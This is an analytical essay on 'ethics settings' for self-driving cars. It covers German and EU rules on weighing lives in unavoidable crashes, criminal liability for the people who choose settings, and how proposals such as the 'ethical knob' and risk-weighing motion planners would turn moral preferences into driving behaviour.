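An ethics setting has to be legal no matter who chooses it, and Germany and the European Union already restrict what a car may do when it can't avoid endangering someone. Neither wrote its rules with adjustable settings in mind, so designers have to work out which settings those rules would permit.

### Germany's rules on weighing lives

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, an auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its 2017 report, *Automated and Connected Driving*, contains 20 rules, three of which deal directly with dilemmas. Rule 7 requires cars to be programmed to allow damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. Rule 8 holds that a choice between one human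 life and another depends too much on the situation to be programmed in a way that is ethically beyond question. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, meaning trading some lives for others, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

The last two parts of rule 9 are hard to reconcile, since a program that minimises injuries will sometimes hit one person to spare three. The commission compared such a program to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk beforehand, when nobody knows which few people it will harm. A program that lowered every road user's risk equally could be justified in the same way. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It was less sure about cases where several people are already in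 imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. It seemed reasonable in those cases to choose the option in which the fewest people die, but the members could not fully agree and asked for more research.

The commission also discussed a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead and a cliff to one side. It worried that a programmer might make the ethically correct choice and still take the decision away from the person whose life was at stake, which is close to Millar's complaint about paternalism. It held that nobody may require drivers or users to give up their lives for others, but it kept its ban on sacrificing uninvolved people. Under these positions, a passenger may refuse to die for a stranger but may not save herself by having the car swerve into a bystander.

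Parliament turned some of this into law with the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, which covers level 4 cars in approved operating areas. The act added a section to Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The car's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm, and to give human life the highest priority when interests conflict. If every option endangers someone's life, the system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

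A 2022 decree added the "Mercedes rule", as Kirchmair (2023) calls it in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. A Mercedes representative had announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first. Under the decree, if a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not put the occupants' protection ahead of theirs.

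A self-protective setting would therefore be unlawful in a German level 4 car, while one that counts everyone equally appears to be allowed. The Mercedes rule restricts only favouritism towards occupants, so it does not rule out a setting that lets an adult travelling alone accept more risk for a stranger's sake. A manufacturer would still need official approval for it. The decree, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires approval even for changes made after a car has its permit.

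### What the Act leaves open

Kirchmair, a legal scholar at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, points out that parliament adopted only part of rule 9. It banned weighing by personal characteristics but neither banned offsetting nor required cars to save the larger group. If a car is heading for five people and could swerve into one, the Act requires it only to reduce harm, so in practice the manufacturer decides what it does. Kirchmair objects to this because he thinks companies and private individuals may not make life-and-death decisions except in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. His objection also applies to personal ethics settings.

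He doesn't think criminal law can simply fill the gap, although German lawyers have discussed similar cases for over a century. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop and must choose whom to hit. In 1951 Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway wagon away from a crowded train, killing three workers. Both men thought the person should not be punished, but they were judging one person's conduct after the event, which does not settle what a legislature should program into every car beforehand.

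Kirchmair looks instead to Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life. In his view, it neither prohibits nor requires a rule that protects the larger group, although the duty to protect life may favour one. The strongest German precedent against such a rule is a 2006 Federal Constitutional Court decision on hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save other people. Kirchmair answers that a car compares probabilities of harm, whereas shooting down a plane means deliberately killing everyone on board. Road users also face a common danger, and someone who doesn't know which group she will be in has reason to prefer the rule that saves more people.

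That reasoning works best if everyone is equally likely to be in the larger group. Someone who usually cycles alone will be in the smaller group more often than someone who takes the bus. The rule might still make her safer, but her risk would fall less than the bus passenger's. The Ethics Commission's vaccination argument required an equal reduction.

### Recent changes, and rules in Europe and Britain

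Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended to 12 May 2026, still contains the 2021 rules on dilemmas. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026) describes a reform bill that aimed, among other things, to provide for digital driver and vehicle documents and digital parking enforcement. Whether a self-driving car should hit one person to avoid hitting five therefore remains an open question in Germany.

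The current Act also accepts cars approved under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, that regulation bans weighing people by personal characteristics and has its own version of the Mercedes rule. Under the regulation, a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should also take account of how vulnerable other road users are. This is consistent with the ban if vulnerability means being on foot or on a bicycle, but it is less clear whether a car may give extra protection to someone who looks frail.

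| Question | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German Act and decree | EU regulation, as adopted in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a car weigh people by age or gender? | No | No | No |
| May it put its occupants first? | It may not sacrifice uninvolved people, but occupants have no duty to die for others | No | No |
| May it hit one person to save five? | No offsetting, but no agreement where all are already in danger | Not addressed | Not addressed |

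Britain has no comparable rules on dilemmas. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard, the safety of a careful and competent human driver, and leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles. In the legal review before the Act, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered more ordinary conflicts, such as whether automated vehicles should mount the pavement or edge through pedestrians, and whether developers should publish their ethics policies. In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on moral dilemmas in the United States.

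### Who is liable for a setting

If a setting leads to a death, a court may have to decide whether the person who chose it committed a crime. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) examines this question for a car whose passenger can set a dial to altruistic, impartial or egoistic. It compares that passenger with a human driver and with a programmer who fixes the car's behaviour in advance.

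The main defence is necessity, which can protect someone who breaks the law to escape a danger. The details vary between countries, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements. The person must face a present danger of serious bodily harm that they did not voluntarily cause and cannot otherwise avoid, and their response must be proportionate to that danger.

| Who dies if the car stays on course, and who if it swerves | Driver who stays on course | Programmer who makes the car stay on course | Passenger who chose "egoistic" |
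|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians, or one bystander | Justified, because she lets people die instead of actively killing someone | Doubtful | The dial makes no difference, and the car should minimise deaths |
| One pedestrian, or the person in the car | Necessity | Depends on the country | Necessity may apply |
| Several pedestrians, or the person in the car | Necessity | No defence | Necessity may apply |

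A programmer has a weaker claim to the necessity defense than a driver because the programmer's own life is not in danger. Legal systems differ on whether necessity covers someone who kills one person to save another. Even where it does, Contissa and colleagues think it could not cover someone who programs the car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. A passenger who turns the dial to "egoistic" is at least protecting her own life, as a driver would be.

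The first row of the table depends on the distinction between acting and failing to act. A driver who doesn't swerve can say she only let events take their course, but someone who writes a rule in advance can't, because "stay on course" is as much an instruction as "swerve". Contissa and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the passenger, who chose her setting before any emergency began.

Choosing in advance also complicates the necessity defence. Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, accepts that there is a present danger once the car meets the obstacle, but notes that the court would be judging the programmer's conduct. A programmer writing code is not facing an emergency, and neither is a passenger who sets her dial three weeks before a crash. Contissa and colleagues reply, in effect, that her own life is directly at stake and that she foresaw this when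 she chose. A court might accept that and treat the setting as acting at the moment of danger, or it might deny her a defence meant for emergencies because she had three weeks to think.

Even if the defence succeeds, it may only excuse her. The Ethics Commission notes that under German law a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, though not necessarily culpably. Such an excuse spares a person from punishment but does not entitle a company to sell the same behaviour as an option. The passenger might also have to pay damages, and Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

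Manufacturers would remain responsible for making the dial work, and they would be liable along with the passenger if it allowed an illegal choice. Contissa and colleagues imagine a passenger who values her own life at 99 times a stranger's. Her car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare her a 2 percent chance of dying, and they doubt that the necessity defense would cover this. They leave it to courts and regulators to decide how much selfishness to allow. German and European rules have since forbidden level 4 cars from giving any preference to occupants, so a manufacturer could not legally offer the egoistic position on those cars there. An impartial or altruistic dial could still shift some responsibility to the passenger.

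### Bracanović's case for having no setting

Bracanović defends cars with no ethics setting by rejecting both personal and mandatory ones. He first argues against personal settings using Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The principle allows a customer to use a delivery driver to get a pizza, and the driver to use the customer to earn wages, because both accept the arrangement. But a passenger whose car kills a pedestrian to save the passenger cannot presume that the pedestrian would have agreed. Selfish settings also fail by utilitarian standards, which count everyone's interests equally and judge rules by their consequences, because such settings favour the passenger and, through the prisoner's dilemma, lead to more deaths overall.

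Under a mandatory setting, the state decides who dies and people's own moral judgement plays no part. Bracanović argues that a referendum would not solve this because a majority can be wrong. He adds a utilitarian objection based on a well-known hospital case, in which surgeons could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and transplanting his organs into them. Most utilitarians oppose this because people would become afraid of hospitals. He argues that cars programmed to sacrifice the smaller group would cause a similar fear in more people, because nearly everyone uses the roads.

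Bracanović accepts that a mandatory harm-minimising setting would save the most lives. For the sake of argument, he supposes that cars without settings would eliminate 80 percent of road deaths and that settings could eliminate the rest. In a country with 3,000 road deaths a year, forgoing settings to avoid the moral damage would then lead to 600 preventable deaths a year. The true number would be much lower because dilemmas are rare, but their rarity also makes widespread fear less likely. He offers no evidence that people would be afraid, and says he aims to show a conceptual similarity.

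The similarity is weaker than he suggests. The surgeons need the visitor's organs, so killing him is how they save the others. If a car swerves away from five people and hits a sixth, the five would have survived even if the sixth had not been there. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair describe a closer match in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which Hölzer discusses. An empty car with failed brakes is about to hit five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small car with one passenger into its path. Here the passenger would be used as a barrier. A ban on such manoeuvres would not have to cover every swerve.

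Bracanović's case against personal settings also depends on his assumption that people would mostly choose selfishly. A passenger travelling alone who chooses to die instead of a child doesn't use anyone else as a means, so the argument gives little reason to forbid that choice.

### Every motion planner distributes risk

A car without an ethics setting still needs a motion planner, the software that chooses its path and speed. A typical planner scores possible paths on factors such as collision risk, comfort and progress, and takes the one with the best score. Suppose one path has a 2 percent chance of hitting a cyclist and another has a 3 percent chance of hitting a barrier. A planner that counts all collisions alike takes the first path. If 30 percent of the cyclist collisions would kill the cyclist and 2 percent of the barrier crashes would kill the passenger, the first path carries a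 0.6 percent risk of a death and the second 0.06 percent. The planner's path is therefore ten times as likely to kill someone, and the cyclist bears that risk, although nobody wrote a rule that favoured the passenger.

If engineers removed the score for collisions or had the car choose at random, the car would still distribute risk, probably in a worse way.

Bracanović could reply that affecting people's risks is different from selecting a victim. A council that sets a speed limit of 50 km/h knows that more people will die than at 30, but nobody accuses it of choosing whom to kill. The distinction seems reasonable, and it supports a narrower version of his proposal that bans explicit rules for trading one life for another. Engineers would still have to make decisions about lane position, following distance and speed. They can measure how a planner divides risk, as Tolksdorf and colleagues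 did in simulation, and if they leave the planner unchanged once they know the result, they have decided to accept that division.

German law already requires some of this weighing. Under the 2022 decree, a level 4 car must detect people, animals and objects around it, predict how they will move and weigh the risks to every interest affected. It must then carry out a suitable manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. A car that ignored differences in risk between people could not meet the requirement to weigh risks. In Germany, "no ethics setting" could therefore only mean limiting what the car may take into account.

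### Braking as the default

Hölzer's proposal that cars should brake by default in crash scenarios comes close to this narrower version, but he defends it on technical grounds. Braking adds less uncertainty than swerving, which requires the car to predict how it will handle and how everyone nearby will react, and to allow for the chance that its sensors have missed someone. Hölzer thinks the German Act supports a similar approach to the United Nations conditions for swerving at level 3, because a car required to reduce harm should swerve only when it can predict reliably enough that swerving will do so. The two sets of rules cover different automation levels, but at both levels the car has to act on its own just before a collision.

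His second reason is fairness. A real dilemma on the road probably means someone has broken a traffic rule, and he finds it questionable to put a law-abiding person at risk to save the one who caused the danger. In Bigman and Gray's study, only a narrow majority of participants (53.1 percent) preferred to spare people who had obeyed the rules when they could also choose equal treatment. The argument is also weaker when the person who broke the rule is a small child.

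He also points out that philosophers still disagree about whether it is permissible to redirect a vehicle towards fewer people. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem, originally thought a bystander was allowed to turn the trolley, but gave up that view in 2008.

Hölzer's technical argument depends on how large the unknown risks are. Suppose five people are ahead and each has a 20 percent chance of dying if the car brakes, for an average of one death. Swerving would hit one other person, who has an 80 percent chance of dying. Swerving is better by 0.2 expected deaths only if the risk of losing control or hitting someone undetected adds less than that. With current sensors, it could easily add more. As prediction improves, this added risk will shrink, and Kirchmair's question about the larger group will become harder to avoid. Hölzer accepts this, since he defends braking only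 until engineers can manage the uncertainty. A braking default would also be convenient for carmakers, including his employer Mercedes-Benz, because it is easier to build and explain than a rule for choosing victims. This convenience doesn't refute his argument, but it makes independent tests of swerving against braking more valuable.

### What public opinion can add

Paulo and Kirchmair start from the idea that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". They want regulators to use public opinion, which would give passengers a collective say through the law instead of letting each one choose from a menu. Their method builds on a procedure called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, in which a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. When the result is unclear, they use human rights as a tie-breaker.

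One argument that self-driving cars should ignore age rests on the right to equal treatment. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million answers from around the world, found a strong preference for saving the young. But it made people choose between younger and older victims, and when Bigman and Gray's participants could choose to treat all ages equally, 61.1 percent did. Moral theories disagree too, since utilitarians might favour the young and Kantians would not. On this argument, the right to equal treatment decides the question because neither surveys nor moral theories settle it.

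Paulo and Kirchmair's most important empirical claim is that most people want cars to save the larger group. They report that 81.6 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred this even when they could choose equal treatment, which 17.9 percent did. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and believes the two figures are swapped. If he is right, most people in that study did not want the car to decide by the number of people saved, and the claim rests mainly on surveys that made participants choose which group to save. It is also unclear what participants thought "equal treatment" would mean for a car heading towards five people.

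Hölzer agrees that public preferences should inform policy, but wants researchers to ask about situations that cars could recognise. He also criticises the method for not specifying how to balance opinion against theory, and notes that human rights may rule out some policies without determining which one is best. His braking default fits most of Paulo and Kirchmair's recommendations, which include reducing risk, respecting traffic rules and limiting active interference. It conflicts with their recommendation to save the greatest number, because a car that always brakes in its lane will sometimes hit the larger group.

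### What a braking default leaves undecided

Braking is the clear choice when someone is in the car's path and every swerve would endanger another person. Under the United Nations rules, a level 3 car must also brake in the tunnel problem, because swerving into the wall is less safe for the passenger. This applies even if the passenger would willingly die for the child.

The default doesn't determine how hard the car should brake when another vehicle is close behind. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 15 m ahead and a lorry 15 m behind. The lorry driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops 3 m short of the pedestrian, but the lorry hits it at about 28 km/h. If it brakes at 5 m/s², the lorry stops just in time, but the car hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. Most people would probably choose full braking, because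 seat belts and bodywork protect the passengers. That choice is a judgement about whose risk matters more, and the manufacturer has to make it in advance.

The default is also of little use after a brake failure, when steering may be the only control left. It would not help the driver Kohler described in 1915, who could no longer stop and had people in front and on both sides.

A rule for emergencies does not cover the driving that leads up to them. Designers still have to choose how fast a car approaches a crossing, and that speed affects how often it will brake for someone it can't avoid hitting.

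## Turning a setting into driving behaviour

A motion planner works with numbers, so engineers must turn a word like "altruistic" into a number or a rule before it can affect how a car approaches a crossing or what it does in a crash. The Ethical Knob, a dial Contissa and colleagues described in 2017, is a simple way to do this.

The basic knob has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, it counts everyone equally and chooses the option with the fewest deaths. If options tie, the car could favour one side by default or choose at random. A passenger could change the setting when a child gets into the car. Egoistic mode could also cover the passenger's family.

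These rules are written for cases where it is certain who will die. On a real road, the car can only estimate how likely each person is to die, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob.

### Weights and probabilities

The continuous knob gives the passenger's life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and a third party's life the weight 1 − *x*. In the simplest case, each option endangers only one side. The car then scores each option by how bad it expects the result to be, which economists call its expected disutility:

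*expected disutility = weight × probability of death × number of people at risk*

The car takes the option with the lower score. In the paper's main example, *x* is 0.6, so the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as a pedestrian's. Swerving would give the passenger a 50 percent chance of dying, and going straight would give a pedestrian a 90 percent chance. The table shows this case, two variations and a more extreme case.

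| Passenger's weight *x* | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it proceeds | Score for swerving | Score for proceeding | The car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Proceeds |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Proceeds |

In the first row, the passenger's preference for herself makes no difference, because a car that weighted both people equally would swerve too. When the pedestrian's risk falls to 70 percent, the passenger's setting decides the outcome. The car goes straight, although the pedestrian is more likely to die than the passenger would have been if the car had swerved.

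The number of people can also change the result. If the car in the first row carried four passengers and there were two pedestrians, swerving would score 1.2 and proceeding 0.72, so the car would go straight even though the knob setting had not changed.

### How far the knob should turn

In the last row of the table, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a one-in-ten chance of dying. A regulator who wants to forbid this trade can use the formula to work out a limit for the knob. If *p* is the passenger's risk from swerving and *q* is the pedestrian's risk from proceeding, the two options score the same when

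*x = q ÷ (p + q)*

The car proceeds if *x* is above that value. With *p* at 0.1 and *q* at 1, the formula gives 1 ÷ 1.1, so *x* must stay below about 0.91 to prevent this trade.

Such a limit may be easier to write as a ratio. At a setting of 0.91, the passenger's life counts about ten times as much as the pedestrian's. If the law allowed it to count at most twice as much, the cap would be 0.67. If the law allowed no preference for occupants, as German and European rules for level 4 cars do, the cap would be 0.5.

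A cap of 0.91 is lenient, because a car set to 0.9 would still kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 12 percent risk of death. The calculation also assumes that the passenger is alone. If four passengers each faced a 10 percent risk, the car would hit the pedestrian rather than swerve at any setting above 0.71. That trade is less unequal, since swerving would kill 0.4 passengers on average, but a regulator who wanted to forbid it would need a lower cap for full cars.

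The low end of the setting has a similar problem. At 0.05, the car would drive its passenger to certain death to spare a pedestrian a 10 percent risk of death. Someone willing to die for a child probably wouldn't want that, so the setting also needs a floor. A floor of 0.1 would rule out this case.

### Adding up risks or protecting the worst-off

The weights don't determine how a car should combine risks to several people. Contissa and colleagues compare two rules in a case where one pedestrian is ahead, three passers-by are to the side, and all four lives have equal weight. Going straight gives the pedestrian a 90 percent chance of dying, and swerving gives each passer-by a 60 percent chance.

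A utilitarian car adds up the risks. Going straight would result in 0.9 expected deaths and swerving in 1.8, so it goes straight. Under a rule that Derek Leben based on the philosopher John Rawls's work, the car instead compares only the risk to the worst-off person under each option. That risk is 90 percent if the car goes straight and 60 percent if it swerves, so the car swerves.

Contissa and colleagues find the second result counterintuitive and use Rawls's own test against it. Rawls asked what rule people would choose if they didn't know which position they would occupy. If the car goes straight, someone equally likely to be any of the four people has a 22.5 percent chance of dying (0.9 ÷ 4). If it swerves, the chance is 45 percent (1.8 ÷ 4). The paper gives this last figure as 0.5, but the error doesn't affect the argument, because swerving doubles the risk even with the correct figure.

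The worst-off rule is more plausible when injuries differ in severity. Suppose going straight would certainly paralyse the pedestrian's legs, while swerving would certainly cost each of the three passers-by the use of one leg. Contissa and colleagues count the pedestrian's injury as 0.6 and each passer-by's as 0.3, so swerving does more harm in total (0.9 against 0.6). Some people would still swerve, because nobody would end up as badly off as the pedestrian would have been. Contissa and colleagues call this conclusion very debatable.

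A passenger who sets the knob to 0.5 hasn't chosen between these rules, which can lead to opposite results. The designer or regulator has to choose one, and the menu should show which one.

### Ethical valence theory

A setting can select a rule for resolving conflicts rather than set a single weight. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) developed ethical valence theory in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. In this theory, every road user has a *claim* not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse their injuries would be. Each also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how acceptable society finds it to protect that kind of person first. A *moral profile* is the rule that combines claims and valences, and is the part most like a passenger's setting.

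They describe two profiles. Risk-averse altruism protects the highest-ranked road user as long as the risk to the car's passengers is not severe. Threshold egoism protects the passengers as long as the risk to someone who ranks above them is not severe. Severity depends on how much the collision changes a person's speed. The threshold is a change of 25 km/h for a pedestrian, 28 km/h for a frontal crash between vehicles and 20 km/h for an impact on the driver's side.

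In the worked example, a car with three people inside must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian ranks highest, followed by the people in the other car and then the car's own passengers.

| Profile | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the lower speed, the altruistic profile protects others and the egoistic profile protects the passengers. At the higher speed, every option is above its severity threshold, so the two profiles swap priorities. A passenger who chose the altruistic profile because she would give her life for a child would then be in a car that runs the child over at 54 km/h. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that such a complete switch may seem extreme, and say that countless compromises are possible.

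Their example ranks the young above the old, which German law forbids. They point out that bans like this may leave only categories such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist" to rank.

In the 2020 version, the ranks affect only unavoidable collisions. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) extends them to ordinary driving. Its planner loses points for getting close to other road users, and the penalty is larger for someone with a stronger claim, so the car slows down or leaves more room for that person on every trip. The setting therefore affects driving much more often, which gives engineers many more chances to see whether it works.

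The 2023 chapter also adds safeguards to a Rawlsian rule for unavoidable collisions. The car keeps following the traffic code and doesn't endanger people who had no part in creating the danger. Within those limits, it minimises the largest expected harm, as long as nobody else's expected harm rises above a danger threshold. If the three passers-by in the earlier example were on the pavement, this car would not swerve into them.

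### Presets based on moral theories

Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose letting the passenger choose a moral theory from a menu on the car's screen. The options are utilitarianism, distributive justice, deontology, a Kantian approach, altruism and ethical egoism. If a crash becomes unavoidable, the car uses the chosen theory and the legal limits stored in its memory to determine its response.

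Each theory ranks the same eight concerns, such as harming as few people as possible, sparing passengers, sparing people outside and avoiding objects. Utilitarianism puts the number of people harmed first, while distributive justice starts with how badly anyone is hurt. Altruism ranks sparing people outside first and sparing passengers second. Egoism swaps those two and keeps the rest of the order. The egoistic preset applies only when equal numbers of people are at risk inside and outside the car. Deontology gives special protection to children and incapacitated people in the car, because they did not knowingly accept the risk of the journey.

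Some of the six theories lead to the same driving behaviour. In the tunnel problem, with one adult inside the car and one child outside, deontology, the Kantian approach and altruism all put people outside first, so the car would swerve whichever of the three the passenger chose. Under egoism, it would go straight. Utilitarianism and distributive justice treat the two people alike, so they do not determine which way the car should go if the injuries would be equally bad.

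The method for comparing manoeuvres is also ambiguous. The concerns have an order of priority, but Millan-Blanquel and colleagues also write that the car will choose the manoeuvre that satisfies the most constraints. Swerving in the tunnel would breach two concerns, harming a passenger and hitting an object, while going straight would breach only one. If the car only counted breaches, it would hit the child under every preset, including altruism. An engineer would probably catch this in simulation, which the researchers left to future work.

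Ranked concerns also leave out probability. The knob can distinguish a 1 percent risk to the passenger from a 50 percent risk, but the rule "do not harm passengers" cannot unless someone adds a threshold.

### Planners that weigh everyone's risk

A setting can also work inside the software that plans every metre of the journey. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that repeats four steps as the car moves:

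1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user.
2. It sorts the paths by validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if nothing better is available.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost based on risk, comfort and progress. If no path is fully valid, only risk counts.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step, then starts again.

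The planner multiplies the probability of a collision by an estimate of the harm it would cause. That estimate comes from American crash data and depends on speed, mass, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle that is hit. It leaves out age and sex. In the underlying formula, the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a closing speed of 30 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

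The planner then distributes risk according to four principles, whose influence engineers can adjust. The first minimises the average risk, the second reduces differences between people's risks, and the third minimises the worst possible harm. The fourth gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. Their risk always counts for something, but a small child who ran into the road would apparently be treated the same way unless engineers made an exception.

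Adjusting these weights can have effects that a passenger would not expect. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 5, in any unit, while another gives each of them a risk of 4. The first path has a lower average risk, 3 rather than 4, but its two risks differ by 4, while the second path's are equal. Once the weight on equality is more than a quarter of the weight on average risk, the planner switches to the second path. The cyclist's risk falls by a fifth, but the passenger's quadruples. Someone who selected "treat everyone equally" might not realise that it could increase the total risk.

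Geisslinger and colleagues tested the principles in 2,000 scenarios and report that a selfish distribution of risk disadvantages weaker road users. They say the framework's weights could be adjusted for different cultures or even individuals, but that further research is needed on whether this is acceptable.

### What newer planners did in tests

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same harm formula to train driving programs by trial and error. In "ethical" mode, the training counted risk to everyone, including the car's occupants, while "selfish" mode counted only risk to the car. They trained the programs in a simulator on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from American cities and tested them on 75 new ones. The table shows the average risks for their main program, EthicAR. The cost limit caps how much risk the program should accumulate, so a lower number is stricter.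 The last row shows a standard program trained without this measure of risk.

| Cost limit | Mode | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| 0.6 | Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | Selfish | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| 0.75 | Ethical | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | Selfish | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| 1.0 | Ethical | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| None | Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |

The ethical mode reduced the risk to others at every limit. At the two stricter limits, the selfish mode also exposed its own car to about 40 percent more risk than the ethical mode. The selfish mode protected its own car better only at the loosest limit. Li and Okhrin suggest that cooperative driving makes everyone safer, including the occupants. That may be right, but the results varied so much around these averages that some of the differences could be due to chance.

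A simpler program in the same tests had the opposite fault, with its ethical mode putting other people at more risk than its selfish mode did at all three limits. Li and Okhrin attribute such reversals to ineffective training. Dangerous moments are so rare in ordinary traffic that the cost signal was close to zero most of the time, which gave the program little to learn from. They addressed this by making EthicAR replay high-risk moments more often during training. The version without this replay had trouble learning to stay within the limit. A learned setting can therefore fail because the program rarely encountered the situations where the setting matters.

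The three cars in the 2026 simulation by Tolksdorf and colleagues fit the knob's formula closely, with the egoistic car at an *x* of 1, the collective car at 0.5 and the altruistic car at 0. Engineers could add positions in between, but they would have to test each one, because a car set halfway between two positions may not behave like a mixture of the two.

The same position can also produce different driving. In one merging scene, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed other drivers could predict its movements well. When it assumed they were less sure what it would do, it slowed down and merged behind the second car. Tolksdorf and colleagues regard this difference as desirable, because a considerate driver shouldn't surprise people. But a passenger who thought "collective" meant "cautious" would not expect the car to accelerate into the gap.

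*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for scoring paths that another planner has already produced. In its test case, a car is behind a cyclist doing 5 km/h on a road with a no-overtaking line. A policymaker wants the car to obey the line, the car's driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want to be followed for long. Each of the three has an adjustable weight in the score.

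With equal weights, the overtake that left the cyclist the smallest gap ranked first, and staying behind ranked last. Equal weights don't make the result neutral, because it also depends on how engineers score each person's interests. A tight pass crosses the line less, which satisfies the policymaker, and it ends the wait that bothers both the driver and the cyclist. A fixed minimum passing distance larger than that gap would have excluded the path before scoring began.

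To discourage lopsided settings, Suryana and colleagues multiply the score by a balance factor, which is 1 for equal weights and 0 if anyone's weight is zero. But the factor depends only on the weights, so it scales all four paths' scores equally and can't change which path the car chooses unless it reduces every score to zero. It is more useful as a warning that a setting is one-sided than for correcting the car's behaviour.

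### What uncertain perception does to a fine setting

All these methods depend on estimates of who is nearby, where they will go and how badly a crash would hurt them. Li and Okhrin assumed that the car perceives its surroundings reliably. They took the future paths of pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings and added some random error. In the 2020 example by Evans and colleagues, the car had everyone's exact position. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that their prediction software often produced physically impossible movements and understated the uncertainty in them, so they used a simpler model instead.

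The knob's formula shows how such errors affect a setting. The car compares the ratio of the two weights with the ratio of the two risks. A setting of 0.6 expresses a mild preference for the passenger, whose life counts 1.5 times as much as the pedestrian's. If the car overestimates the pedestrian's risk relative to hers by a factor of two, it behaves as if her life counted 0.75 times as much, which is a mildly altruistic setting of 0.43. If it underestimates that risk by a factor of two, it behaves as if her life counted three times as much, which is a strongly selfish setting of 0.75.

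With errors of that size, the knob can have only a few meaningful positions. The ratio of weights must differ by at least a factor of four between neighbouring settings, or their effects will overlap. Between a floor of about 0.09 and a cap of about 0.91, that allows positions at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A dial with a hundred steps would offer precision that the car doesn't have. This spacing assumes errors of a factor of two, and estimates for rare crashes could easily be worse.

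Regulators would need to allow for the same errors when they set a cap. A cap of 0.91 would keep a car from choosing a pedestrian's certain death over a 10 percent risk to its passenger when the car estimates the risks correctly. If the car underestimates the pedestrian's relative risk by half, the cap would have to fall to 0.83 to prevent the same choice.

Rules with thresholds are sensitive in a different way. Under risk-averse altruism, a crash into the wall counts as severe above 28 km/h. The car hits the wall to spare the pedestrian just below that speed and hits the pedestrian just above it, so an error of 1 km/h could reverse the decision.

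Evans and colleagues include some uncertainty about the car's own movements. In their example, each manoeuvre has an 80 percent chance of going as planned, and otherwise the car ends up on a neighbouring path. When it aims for the pedestrian, who stands between the other two obstacles, it has a 10 percent chance of hitting the oncoming car and a 10 percent chance of hitting the wall. Averaging over these outcomes is better than ignoring them, but it can't help with a person the sensors have missed, because that person's estimated risk is zero and multiplying it by any weight leaves it at zero.

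### Checking that a setting does what it promises

Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that decides by itself whom to serve. It has no concept of age or sex, but people who watch it notice that it serves young men and never old women. An ethics setting needs the same scrutiny, because engineers can't infer its effect from its name or even its formula. They have to observe what the car does.

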